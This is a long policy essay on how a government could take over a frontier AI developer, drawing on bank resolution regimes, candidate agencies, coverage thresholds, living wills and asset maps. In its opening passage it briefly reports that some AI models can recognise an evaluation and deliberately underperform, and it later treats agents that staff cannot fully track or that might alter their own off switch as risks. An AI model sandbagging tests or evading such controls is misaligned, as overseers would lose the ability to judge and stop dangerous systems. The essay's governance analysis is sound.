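The second test helps this much only if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Tests that use similar questions tend to make the same mistakes. Mehta cites research showing that some models can recognise an evaluation and deliberately underperform, and such a model might well pass both tests.

A single alarm could justify sending in inspectors or pausing a release, since the authority can reverse either step within days. Before taking over the company, the authority could wait until a second test confirms the danger or the company refuses to allow one.

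## The resolution authority and the firms it would cover

A body with the power to take over an AI developer would have to recognize when a model was dangerous, control the company after the takeover, and resist pressure from officials who wanted the model for themselves. No American agency can do all three. Bank resolution regimes divide this kind of work among several bodies, and the division affects how quickly and honestly officials act.

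### How bank regimes assign the job

Many countries keep resolution apart from day-to-day supervision. A supervisor who has approved a bank's managers for years has reason to hope the bank will recover, because closing it looks like admitting a mistake. In the 1980s the Federal Home Loan Bank Board chartered American savings and loan institutions, promoted the industry, supervised it and oversaw its insurance fund. It let hundreds of insolvent institutions stay open while their losses grew, and Congress abolished it in 1989. The drawback of separation is that supervisors hold information the resolution authority needs quickly. EU law lets one institution do both jobs if the resolution staff work separately and report to different managers.

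The Single Resolution Board does not supervise banks; the European Central Bank supervises the largest ones in the euro area. Banks fund the board through a levy, and its full-time members serve a single five-year term. It has a few hundred staff and depends on national authorities to carry out its decisions. Spain's FROB, for example, carried out the sale of Banco Popular.

The Bank of England both supervises and resolves banks, in separate departments. In a crisis, its resolution staff can turn to colleagues who know the failing bank or lend to the market, which probably helped when SVB's UK subsidiary failed. The Bank needs the Treasury's consent if a resolution would put public money at risk.

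The FDIC resolves failed banks, insures deposits, and supervises several thousand mostly smaller banks. It had about 6,000 staff in 2023 and is funded by the premiums that banks pay. Unlike the Single Resolution Board, it can run a failed bank itself. It was designed to be independent, but Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, points out that the president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will.

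Even the FDIC was short of capacity in 2023. Its review of Signature's failure found that an average of 40 percent of the posts for large-bank examiners in its New York region had been vacant or filled by temporary staff since 2020. That September its inspector general reported that the agency had not consistently focused on Title II in the twelve years since Congress passed it, and had not fully established key elements needed to use it. An AI authority with a few dozen staff and years between cases could lose focus even more easily.

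### What an AI authority would need

The FDIC can act over a weekend because the law gives it all the powers of a company's directors and officers at once. An AI authority would need the same powers, plus the right to enter offices and data centres and give orders to the staff. That right would have to extend to cloud companies, which may hold the only working copies of the weights.

The authority could keep most of a developer's employees, as the FDIC does at failed banks, so it would not need enough engineers to run the company alone. But it would need some technical staff of its own to take control of access to the weights, confirm that a model is offline and notice if the company's engineers are misleading them. Some would need security clearances, because tests for biological or cyber weapons can produce classified results. Thomas puts the pay of a high-quality AI engineer at roughly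 $1 million a year. Fifty would cost about $50 million a year, which is little by the industry's standards, but their salaries would be far above ordinary civil service pay.

The authority would also need to know the company before an emergency. ARI proposes a standing team to examine each developer's safety practices, like the teams the Federal Reserve uses for the largest banks. Examiners would have to immediately report any imminent risk of severe harm, and the government could use their findings to support an emergency order. ARI also proposes rotating the examiners and restricting moves between their jobs and jobs at the companies they inspect. Such a team would already have been familiar with Anthropic by the time of the June 2026 order.

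With so few developers, the authority would lack real cases to learn from, so it would have to rehearse takeovers. It would need some independence from the agencies that promote AI, buy it or own shares in it. The savings and loan regulator failed partly because it also promoted the industry, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how much a large customer may want to control a model.

### CAISI, the export-control bureau and the Energy Department

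The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models before release. It has the most relevant expertise of any civilian agency but no power to stop a company. Developers grant it access voluntarily, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

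OpenAI's June blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), would strengthen CAISI in stages. Congress would first make it permanent, fund it and let it hire quickly at competitive pay. Its director would report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior cabinet member. Security agencies would lend it staff and share data with it, and it would get access to classified computers. Testing would become compulsory only after these steps, and the testers could not block a model. CAISI would also certify private assessors to check developers periodically, including the security of their weights and the models they use only internally.

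These checks would give a resolution authority much of the information it needs. There is a fair argument for not also giving the testers the power to block a model's release, since bank regimes often separate those who examine a firm from those who close it. But that separation only works if someone else can act on the findings, and OpenAI leaves the release decision with the developer.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique that borrows OpenAI's title, Khan (2026) questions whether the government could do the testing soon. The government has secret intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers, but lacks guaranteed access to the models, the newest methods and the developers' talent. Agencies also have no workable way to share clearances and data for testing. Khan suggests that because there are only about five frontier labs, government testers could be faster and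 more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

CAISI has since become weaker in some respects. A House committee advanced a bill in June to establish it in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026), but its director resigned in July after three months, and the head of its parent agency took over temporarily (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). By November the centre, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Its officials had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). Outsiders would find it hard to trust a finding of danger from a body that reports informally to the White House and doesn't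 publish its research.

The Commerce Department's export-control bureau can stop a model within hours, as it did with Anthropic's in June. But its powers cover only exports, so it cannot replace a developer's managers or secure the weights. It is also part of a department that promotes American business. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists the bureau among agencies that help businesses "compete internationally, protect national security, and grow".

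Thomas accepts that Commerce leans towards industry but would still put a new AI supervisor there, built from CAISI's testing staff. Thomas argues that without truly independent agencies, any supervisor will follow the party in power, whichever department houses it. This is a reasonable view of routine supervision, but for a takeover it gives too little weight to Commerce's permanent job of helping companies sell abroad. Under either party, its officials would have to shut down a product that their colleagues were promoting.

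The Energy Department's national laboratories employ weapons scientists with security clearances and run classified supercomputers. The department also keeps teams ready for nuclear emergencies, so it has more relevant experience than the other candidates. Thomas rejects it as a supervisor because it lacks a regulatory culture and would see every question in terms of energy. These objections matter less for securing a model, which is an operational job. But the laboratories use advanced AI in their own research and might be reluctant to give a seized model back. It would be safer for the department to supply people and secure facilities than to make the decisions.

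### What became of the Finra-style watchdog

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or Finra, is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Thomas proposed a similar body for AI in April 2026. Google adopted the idea in June, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued for it in an essay on July 14. Under Google's plan, developers would submit models up to thirty days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of releasing them in the United States.

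Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator reporting to the SEC. The article, which Claims Journal also published, said White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan but President Trump had not yet seen it. It was unclear how the body would test models, who would pay for it and what the SEC would do.

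The advantages of a private body are that it could match industry pay for engineers and that the president could not dismiss its board. Thomas would give independent members a majority, as on Finra's board, which has 12 public members and 10 from the industry. A charge on companies that supply computing power would fund the new body, so no single developer could threaten its budget.

The Council on Foreign Relations is less confident about industry funding. It compares the arrangement to credit-rating agencies before 2008, which were paid by the companies whose debt they rated. It also warns that a body with early access to every developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Thomas concedes that the SEC lacks the technical expertise and clearances to evaluate models for cyber or biological threats.

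Fortune (2026) explains the choice of the SEC by calling it the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies and oversee them. That claim seems too narrow, since Thomas describes a similar arrangement in which the federal energy regulator supervises a private organisation that sets reliability standards for the electricity grid.

The Constitution is a bigger obstacle to giving such a body a takeover power. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that Finra itself is unconstitutional. The Cato Institute (2026) takes the more moderate view that courts have let private bodies help with regulation while public officials keep the final say, but that a private body needs more supervision the more it can coerce people. Seizing a company is about as coercive as regulation gets, so a Finra-style body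 could examine developers and pass its evidence to a public authority, which would decide on the takeover. Thomas's design already leaves suspensions and large fines mainly to the government supervisor.

The administration circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory body, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. On September 29 Trump and the leaders of several companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord instead. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that each company promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it gives the government no power over a company that breaks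 it.

Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its job is to coordinate federal policy so that America keeps its lead in AI and the public benefits, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its members include the head of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to Trump and Wiles. Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). In early December RealClearPolitics' *White House's New SI Force Should Be Used To Win* (2026) still described the force as new and discussed what it had a chance to do.

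The task force could get agencies to cooperate in an emergency, and Clayton's intelligence role could help with classified information. But a presidential task force has no statutory power to take over a company. It also brings together officials who promote AI, buy it and investigate the companies that make it, and all of them answer to the White House.

### Britain, the EU and a new body

Britain's AI Security Institute has more than a hundred technical staff and has tested many leading models. But it works through voluntary agreements and belongs to the government department that promotes the British technology industry.

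The EU's AI Office has stronger legal backing. Under the AI Act, the European Commission, which includes the office, can demand documents, evaluate a general-purpose model and order its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. These powers resemble the blocking orders that Anthropic and ARI want for the United States. They don't allow the Commission to run a company, and most frontier developers keep their managers and weights outside the EU. The Commission also spends public money to build up a European AI industry.

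The table compares the candidates. None of them has tested procedures for taking over a developer.

| Candidate | Power over a developer | Technical staff | Standing access | Distance from promoters, buyers and owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | None | Expert but few | No; developers consent to each test | Weak; part of Commerce and reports informally to the White House |
| Export-control bureau | Can restrict exports of a model | Mainly export specialists | No | Weak; part of Commerce |
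| Energy Department | None specific to AI developers | Many, with clearances and secure computers | No | Mixed; uses AI in its own research |
| Finra-style body | Could examine and impose lighter penalties | Could pay industry rates | Yes, if membership were compulsory | Strong from the president, weaker from industry |
| Super Intelligence Force | None of its own | Would borrow from agencies | No | Very weak |
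| UK AI Security Institute | None | Strong | No; voluntary agreements | Weak; part of a department that promotes technology |
| EU AI Office | Can restrict or recall a model in the EU | Growing | Can demand documents and access | Mixed; the Commission also funds AI |
| New FDIC-like body | Whatever Congress grants | None at first | Whatever Congress grants | Potentially strong |

Thomas calls a new independent agency the cleanest option but the hardest to get through Congress, and expects it could take years to set up. Congress could more easily create a smaller authority that only prepared and carried out takeovers, with CAISI doing the testing and the Energy Department supplying secure facilities and extra staff. New Consensus's FDIC-Tech would take on a much larger role, including permanent public control. The weakness of a small authority is that it would depend on other agencies in an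 emergency, as the Single Resolution Board depends on national authorities. It would need the right to call on named staff at other agencies at once, and regular exercises with them.

### Which companies the law would cover

Under American bank law, regulators have tried listing important firms in advance. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators that the Treasury Secretary chairs, can place a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's distress could threaten financial stability. In 2013 and 2014 the council designated AIG, Prudential, MetLife and GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric.

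All four have since left the list. GE Capital sold most of its business, and the council released it in 2016. MetLife sued, and a federal judge struck down its designation that year, partly because the council had not considered what designation would cost the company. The council released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, under a new administration. GE Capital's case shows that designation can push a company to become less of a threat, but the other three cases suggest that a list may be empty when a crisis comes.

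Title II avoids this problem by having no preset list, and an AI law could do the same. Only designated developers would have to write plans and admit examiners, but the takeover power would apply to any developer that met the trigger. A developer that challenged its designation in court could therefore still be taken over if it met the trigger.

Congress would still have to define a frontier AI developer. ARI would cover a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Thomas would use the same compute threshold without the spending test, and would let the supervisor add companies that had clearly arranged their business to avoid the threshold.

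Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should regulate companies instead of models. They suggest deciding which companies to cover by their total yearly spending on AI research or computing, and expect this test to cover five to ten American firms.

They object to compute thresholds mainly because training compute no longer tracks ability closely. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many frontier models at coding but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Models also perform better when they get more computing power to work on each question, which a training threshold doesn't count. Training compute is also hard to measure. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to include failed training runs and the compute used to generate artificial training data, and how to treat a small model whose design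 came from a larger one.

Suppose a developer spends $3 billion a year on training, but its largest run uses only 8 × 10²⁵ operations because its methods are efficient. It would fall outside ARI's definition, which requires a developer to meet both tests, and outside Thomas's unless the supervisor added it. A spending test would cover it. The case is realistic because, according to Thomas, only a handful of models on the market exceed 10²⁶ operations. However, a single larger run would bring the developer under either definition.

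The case for covering companies rather than models is even stronger for resolution than for ordinary regulation, because an authority takes control of managers, contracts and computers, which belong to a company. Ball and Ramakrishnan also note that some of the worst risks, such as employees sabotaging safety systems or leaking secret training methods, don't come from a single model. But spending measures size, and training costs are falling, so a small company could copy a leading model or build a dangerous one cheaply. Allowing the authority to take over a developer outside the list would deal with that case, though the authority would have no plan for it.

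### When the government owns shares

In July 2026 OpenAI was in very early talks about giving the US government a 5 percent stake, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*. OpenAI hoped other developers would do the same. At the time, the government was deciding when OpenAI could release its newest models widely, and Axios noted that a stake would give the government a financial interest in such decisions.

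At the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI later sought, a 5 percent stake would be worth $62.5 billion. If an order to withdraw a model cut the company's value by a fifth, the government would lose $12.5 billion on paper. That loss is small compared with the federal budget, and the government already loses tax revenue when a large company does badly. The political pressure could be greater, because one idea was to put the shares into investment accounts for American households, and millions of voters would then see their balances fall after a takeover.

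A stake in only one developer would also give officials a reason to treat its competitors more harshly. Stakes in every developer would remove that bias but make the government more reluctant to act against the industry as a whole. The government's 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel had risen nearly 400 percent in value by then, making such investments more tempting.

Separate management of the government's shares would help. In 2008 the British government had a company, UK Financial Investments, manage its shares in the banks it had rescued, at arm's length from ministers. This would offer less protection in the United States, because the president could probably remove both the person managing the shares and the head of the resolution authority. Some critics of the OpenAI proposal would rather tax the companies' income or the output of their models. That would avoid the problems of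 ownership, but a tax on output would also bring in less money whenever a model went offline.

If Congress copied Title II, the Treasury Secretary would make the final decision on a takeover. The Treasury would also be an obvious choice to hold the government's shares, so the law would have to give one of these jobs to somebody else.

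## Who writes the plan, the firm or the authority

Whichever official decides on a takeover, someone has to plan it in advance. American banks do most of this planning themselves, while in the European Union and Britain the resolution authority does it. For an AI developer, the choice also affects security, because a plan for taking control of the company would be very useful to someone trying to steal its models.

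### How American regulators review living wills

A living will must not assume extraordinary government support. If the Federal Reserve and the FDIC both judge it "not credible", they tell the company its deficiencies and set a deadline for a new version. If the new version also fails, they can raise the company's capital or liquidity requirements or limit its growth. A company that still has no credible plan two years later may have to sell parts of its business. Suska points out that the statute doesn't define "credible". The agencies can also identify a less serious problem, called a shortcoming, which the company must fix in its next plan.

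The FDIC and the Federal Reserve have often disagreed, and they can impose penalties only after a joint finding. The FDIC alone rejected the eleven plans in 2014. In April 2016 both agencies rejected the plans of five of the eight largest banks: JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, State Street and Bank of New York Mellon. The FDIC alone rejected Goldman Sachs's plan and the Federal Reserve alone rejected Morgan Stanley's, so only Citigroup satisfied both. The agencies published their detailed letters to the banks. They objected, for example, that JPMorgan had estimated its cash needs for only seven days after a bankruptcy filing and had ignored the possibility that foreign governments would freeze its subsidiaries' money.

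Wells Fargo's revised plan failed again that December. The agencies barred the bank from creating new international units or buying nonbank subsidiaries until it produced a better one. They have never gone as far as ordering a sale.

In June 2024 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC criticised how four banks planned to unwind their derivatives: Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Citigroup. The FDIC considered Citigroup's problem a deficiency, but the Federal Reserve's milder finding of a shortcoming stood. All four banks had fixed these problems in their July 2025 plans, according to RegReport's *Fed, FDIC say no shortcomings found in biggest banks’ 2025 resolution plans* (2026). In letters of May 2026, the agencies reported no shortcomings at the eight largest American banks or at 56 foreign banks. Gould (2026), who as Comptroller of the Currency supervises national banks and sits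 on the FDIC's board, abstained from the FDIC's vote on the letters. He found them fairly mild but called the process behind them "extralegal".

If two agencies reviewed an AI developer's plan, the law would need to specify whose view prevailed and require them to respond faster than the bank regulators did. The banks waited until August 2014 for comments on their 2013 plans. After a similar delay, a frontier AI developer would probably have replaced the models its plan described.

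### Plans that the authority writes

A European bank writes a recovery plan, which explains how its managers would rescue it. The resolution authority starts from that plan, adds operational and financial data from the bank, and writes the resolution plan itself, as Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026) explains. If the authority finds serious obstacles to a resolution, the bank has four months to propose a remedy. The authority can reject the proposal and order its own remedy, such as selling assets or changing the group's legal structure. The bank is entitled to see only a summary of the finished plan.

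An authority can also plan for the wrong failure, as the Single Resolution Board did with Banco Popular.

The Bank of England writes British resolution plans too, but it also requires the largest banks to assess their own preparations and publish a summary. Each bank assesses whether it would have enough financial resources in a resolution, could keep operating, and could coordinate its response and communicate with the authorities and markets. The Bank of England publishes its own assessment as well. In the first round, in 2022, it found shortcomings at three of the eight banks but concluded that any of the eight could fail without public money or a break in essential services. Investors and journalists can compare the banks' claims with the regulator's view without seeing the plans themselves.

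### The American dispute

Holding companies write living wills for a bankruptcy, and an FDIC rule also requires large insured banks to write separate plans for their own receivership. Gould, who used to draft both kinds of plan for banks, criticized the receivership plans in a January speech, *Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould* (2026).

Gould argues that whoever would run the procedure should plan it. In a corporate bankruptcy, the managers usually draft a plan and take it to the court, so it makes sense for a holding company to write one in advance. In a bank receivership, the FDIC takes over and the managers have no such role. A rule that makes banks explain how the FDIC should resolve them therefore shifts the agency's duty onto them, and Gould says that "the business of banking does not include planning for one's failure." He adds that no statute explicitly authorises the rule, and that it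 lets the FDIC influence how healthy banks organise themselves.

Gould's evidence that the plans do harm is weaker. He cites an estimate by Michael Ohlrogge, a law professor at New York University, that resolving failed banks has cost at least $45 billion more than it should have over fifteen years, and worries that planning contributed. But those costs began rising with the 2008 financial crisis, before the FDIC required any plans. Gould also cites the FDIC's inspector general, who found the agency poorly prepared for the failure of large regional banks. The inspector general partly blamed a pause in the plans from 2018 to 2021 and a shortage of staff to review them, which suggests the FDIC had done too little planning.

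Gould has a better case about how regulators treated the holding companies. He says the five plans that failed in 2016 fell short of expectations that the agencies had never published. The agencies then issued guidance that banks treated as binding, although nobody outside the agencies had been able to comment on it. He would keep these living wills, because the law requires them, but ask for one only every five to ten years.

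On June 25 the FDIC proposed rewriting its rule for insured banks along similar lines. According to Cleary Gottlieb, the proposal would remove more than half of the required content. Banks would no longer have to choose a resolution strategy, invent a failure scenario, value themselves or identify obstacles to their resolution. They would describe their reliance on affiliates, identify key staff they share with them, and map their computer systems. They would also list the times of day when they finish processing deposits and loans, so that the FDIC would know when it could stop money moving. The asset threshold would rise from $50 billion to $100 billion, exempting 16 of the 48 banks now covered, and the rest would all file every three years.

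The FDIC would also stop judging whether a submission was credible. It would check that the bank had met the requirements and ask about anything unclear. Cleary Gottlieb observes that the proposal would bring the American system closer to the European one, because the FDIC would be responsible for the strategy. But a European authority can order a bank to remove obstacles to its resolution, while the FDIC would give up much of the leverage it has under the current rule.

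Comments on the proposed rule closed on August 31, and the FDIC seems not to have adopted a final version by early December. It has excused banks from filing in October 2026 and throughout 2027, according to Orrick (2026). According to Compliance Alliance (2026), the first submissions under a new rule would come at least 270 days after it took effect. If another large bank fails before then, the FDIC may have to rely on old plans.

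### Why make the firm write anything

Suska defends living wills while conceding that no regulator will ever simply carry one out as written. A company has little reason to plan for its own failure unless the law requires it, because most of the damage falls on other people. Writing the plan also forces the company to produce information that regulators might not know to ask for. A former Lehman executive objected that regulators had plenty of data about Lehman and did nothing with it. Suska replies that a living will could help them work out which data matter.

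Suska sees two other benefits. Managers who have to imagine their company's collapse may become less overconfident, as in the "premortem" exercises that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recommended. An approved plan also lets people compare what officials later do with what was planned. If officials depart from the plan, they may have a good reason, or they may be protecting a politically powerful group from losses.

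The FDIC's proposal would keep most of the information in living wills, but it would do much less to make managers think about failure or to commit officials to a course of action, because a map of computer systems does neither. An AI law could keep both benefits by requiring the developer to write a short account of how it thinks it might fail, separate from the facts about its systems.

### Who should plan the takeover of an AI developer

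Gould's principle works well for AI developers. If a developer went into ordinary bankruptcy, its managers would take part, so they should plan for that. If the government seized the company, the authority would be in charge, so it should write the takeover plan. But only the developer knows where its model weights are, which engineers can stop a training run and what would break if they did. Sometimes even the developer doesn't know what its systems are doing, as OpenAI found with its agents in 2026, so examiners would need to check the information it provides.

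A developer might also benefit from a bad plan. Suska offers a cynical explanation for why Wells Fargo's plan failed a second time in 2016: a bank that seems impossible to wind down looks more likely to get a bailout, so it can benefit from a rejected plan if the penalties are mild. The temptation would be greater for a solvent AI developer, whose managers would lose control of a valuable company in a takeover. They could exaggerate how long a safe shutdown takes or fail to list a backup copy of the weights.

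This is a good reason to ask the developer mainly for facts. An inspector can check those by searching for an unlisted copy or timing a shutdown, but experts could argue for months about whether a strategy is credible. The authority has its own incentive to plan badly and might write a plan that lets the government keep a useful model, so somebody independent should review its work as well.

### What safety frameworks leave out

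The closest thing AI developers have to a firm-written plan is a safety framework, a published policy on how the company will test for dangerous capabilities and respond to them. California requires large developers to publish one and follow it.

These frameworks resemble a European bank's recovery plan more than a living will, because they describe what the company will do while its own managers remain in charge. They are not designed to show a new manager which cloud accounts hold the weights, who can revoke access, which suppliers must be paid that week or which customers would be in danger if a model stopped. Most of this information should be secret, so it should not be added to the frameworks, which are public. No American agency can reject a framework as not credible.

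### Who should hold the plan

Keeping part of an American living will confidential protects the bank from competitors. Suska describes the public part as typically 15 to 30 abstract pages, and the FDIC's proposal would drop it for insured banks. The risk from a leak is much greater for an AI developer, because a full takeover plan would show where the weights are, who can access them and how to lock the managers out. A foreign intelligence service could use it as a guide to stealing the model.

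Government offices also leak information. In *Full Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould* (2026), delivered at the FDIC's June board meeting, Gould cited a breach of bank data at his own agency and argued that regulators should explain how they protect the data they collect. An AI authority could keep its takeover plan on classified computers, limit access to a named list of people, and store the locations of the weights separately from the instructions for entering the buildings. Neither the authority's plan nor the developer's own file should contain passwords or encryption keys, and the developer should keep its file away from any system its AI agents can read.

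Too much secrecy would make abuse easier. Gould warns that regulators can use confidentiality to hide changes in policy, and an AI authority could use it to hide a plan to give a model to the armed forces. An inspector general and a few members of Congress could read the whole plan and check it against the law. Suska suggests publishing a bank's full living will within a year of its failure. For an AI developer, the authority could publish the plan without the security details and explain where it had departed from the plan.

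### Outlines of the documents

The developer would write the AI living will and the authority would check it. Several of the will's entries adapt the FDIC's proposal. For example, a list of ways to stop each model serves the same purpose as a bank's processing times.

| Part of the AI living will | What the developer would supply |
|---|---|
| Models and weights | Every model, including those used only internally, with the location of each copy of the weights and the roles that can copy or change them |
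| Stopping a model | The steps and time needed to switch it off, halt its training and stop any agents it is running |
| Computing power | Data centres and cloud accounts, with their owners and anyone who can cut off access |
| Essential staff | The people who run and secure each system, including any who also work for an affiliate |
| Legal structure | Which company owns the weights, employs the staff and signs the main contracts |
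| Outside dependence | Customers who could not safely lose the service, and how long they could manage without it |
| Cash | Payments due over the next 90 days and the money available |
| Failure | A few pages on the likeliest financial and technical disasters, and how the company would handle a bankruptcy |
| Known gaps | Unfixed security problems, and systems the developer does not fully understand |

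The authority would write the takeover plan in the order in which its staff would use it:

1. **Authority to act:** the legal grounds, the officials who must approve the takeover, and draft orders for each trigger.
2. **First hours:** who goes to each site, whose access they suspend, and how they secure the weights without locking out the engineers they need.
3. **First weekend:** interim managers, messages to staff, suppliers and customers, and the contacts at other agencies.
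4. **Choices for each model:** whether to keep it running, restrict it or switch it off, and what evidence would justify each choice.
5. **Resistance:** what to do if managers refuse to cooperate, key staff resign or part of the living will proves false.
6. **Limits:** a ban on retraining the models or passing them to other agencies for their own use, and a record of every copy made.
7. **Return:** the conditions for ending public control, and who confirms that the government has kept no copy of the weights.

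The developer would see a summary of this plan and could attach its objections. Following the British model, it would also publish a few pages each year on whether it could stop its models, secure the weights and keep essential services running under new managers. The authority would publish its own assessment alongside them.

Annual updates would be too slow for an AI developer's living will. The FDIC proposes that banks report material changes between the filings they make every three years. An AI developer could do the same, reporting within days of moving its weights to a new data centre, starting to use a more capable model internally or losing someone on the list of essential staff.

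## Making an AI developer ready to be taken over

An accurate living will is of little use if the company can't do what it describes. In Hill's example, banks must list key employees in their plans, but it matters more that a bank can produce a correct list on the day it fails. Regulators in Britain and the EU now test what banks can do at short notice, and an AI authority would need to do the same with developers.

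### What banks must be able to do

Under its Resolvability Assessment Framework, the Bank of England judges banks on three outcomes: adequate financial resources, continuity of business, and coordination and communication. Only banks with at least £100 billion in retail deposits have to publish a summary of their preparations, but smaller banks must achieve the same outcomes if the Bank of England plans to resolve them through a bail-in or a transfer to a new owner.

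To stay in business, a bank needs a map of its critical functions (the services the public could not easily do without) and everything that supports them. Suppose a British bank processes payments with software that a sister company runs in India, while a third company in the group employs the engineers. If the authority sells the British bank, the other two companies must keep serving it under a temporary contract called a transitional service agreement. Writing that contract quickly requires knowing which company does what.

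The FDIC's proposed rule for insured banks shows how detailed such a map can be. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *FDIC Proposes Revisions to Insured Depository Institution Resolution Planning Rule* (2026), banks would list the legal owner, location, key staff, licences and supplier contracts of each important computer system. They would also identify key staff who need the bank's sponsorship to work in the United States. An AI authority would want to know this about a developer's staff too, since the June 2026 export order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's newest models.

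A bank must also be able to value itself quickly, because the authority has to know the size of the losses before it can impose them on anyone. The Bank of England (2021) may treat poor valuation systems as a barrier to resolution and order a bank to improve them.

The current British assessment includes timed tests. *Preparations for the third Resolvability Assessment Framework (RAF) assessment* (Smith, 2026), a February letter to banks' finance chiefs, sets out the deadlines. Each bank imagines a crisis at least as severe as the one in the Bank of England's 2025 stress test, including a run and a damaged reputation. It has 48 hours to produce details of its financial contracts, and 48 hours to supply data on every debt that a bail-in might affect, as of a date chosen by the Bank of England that isn't a month-end. The bank then has two weeks to rank its restructuring options. The Bank of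 England picks one or more of the harder options, and the bank gets four weeks to plan them in detail and one week to draft a transitional service agreement.

The Bank of England will publish its findings in June 2027. Its previous round, in 2024, looked closely at financial resources and found new problems, none of them likely to prevent a resolution. The deadlines of several weeks are reasonable for a restructuring, but even 48 hours would be too long in a failure as fast as SVB's. An authority dealing with a dangerous AI model would need some answers within an hour or two.

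### The FDIC's discounts for readiness

In June, Hill told the FDIC's board that when SVB failed, it could not quickly fill an online data room with accurate information for bidders, S&P Global reported. Buyers who cannot check what they are getting bid less or stay away, and the FDIC's insurance fund bears the cost.

The FDIC has therefore proposed to lower the insurance fees of large banks that prepare. A bank's fee rate would fall by half a basis point, or 0.005 percentage points, if it could put everything on the FDIC's list into a data room within 48 hours. The list includes the bank's accounts, loan data, main contracts and recent risk reports, and a bank that supplied only part of it would get no reduction. The FDIC would run the test every three years, with at least four weeks' notice.

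A bank would save another half basis point by agreeing to give the FDIC temporary access to its systems, including its central accounts and its deposit and loan records. The FDIC would use this access to build its own systems for receiving a failed bank's data. It expects the first round to take four years, with follow-up visits every seven years. Banks would get the discount as soon as they signed up, but would have to repay it if they did not provide access.

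The FDIC charges its fee on a bank's total assets minus its tangible equity. A bank with $200 billion in assets and $20 billion in tangible equity would pay on $180 billion, and each discount would be worth $9 million a year. Gould called the idea creative but said the FDIC must make its standards clear and the work worthwhile for banks.

The discounts would replace the FDIC's existing power to make banks demonstrate their capabilities. This is risky, because a badly run bank may be the least likely to volunteer. Four weeks' notice also makes the test much easier than a real failure. On the other hand, the FDIC is taking on more of the work itself. In November it proposed to scrap a rule requiring the largest banks to be able to identify their insured depositors within 24 hours of failing, and to do the calculation with its own systems instead, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register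 Watch* (2026).

A similar discount would do little to motivate AI developers. They pay no deposit insurance fees, and $9 million would not influence a company worth more than $1 trillion. Congress would do better to make the tests compulsory for designated developers. A data room would still be useful if an insolvent developer needed a buyer, but it should not contain the model weights. Bidders could read test results and try the models on the developer's computers.

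### A map of the developer's assets

The asset map would be the detailed working file that supports the developer's living will. The entries in this table are typical examples, because every developer is organised differently.

| Asset | Owner | Location | Dependency | What an authority would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and earlier checkpoints | The developer or a subsidiary | Cloud storage, the machines that run the models, and backups | Storage accounts and encryption keys | A count of every copy and a way to block new ones |
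| Training code and data | The developer; other companies may own some of the data | Code libraries and storage | Engineers who know which version produced which model | A way to halt training and preserve the records |
| Signing and encryption keys | The developer | Specialised hardware, often in a cloud company's data centre | A few administrators | Trusted replacements for those administrators and a safe order for changing the keys |
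| Serving systems | The developer or its cloud suppliers | Several data centres | Weights, keys, safety filters and networks | Separate controls to stop, restrict or keep running each model |
| Computing contracts | Whichever company in the group signed them | Legal and finance records | Payments and supplier consent | Due dates and a contact at each supplier who answers at night |
| Evaluation records | The developer and outside testers | Internal databases and testers' files, some of them classified | The exact model version and test settings | Complete results, including known ways around the safeguards |
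| Running agents | The team or customer that started them | Internal networks and outside services | Passwords, tools and computing power | A live list of what each agent may do, and an off switch that no agent can alter |
| Key people | Not owned; the developer, an affiliate or a contractor employs them | Offices and homes, sometimes abroad | Pay, work permits and willingness to stay | Current phone numbers and a trained deputy for each person |

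A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. Earlier checkpoints belong on the map because one saved before safety training may have most of the finished model's abilities without its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Encryption keys are secret codes that unlock scrambled data, while signing keys are used to prove that software or an instruction is genuine.

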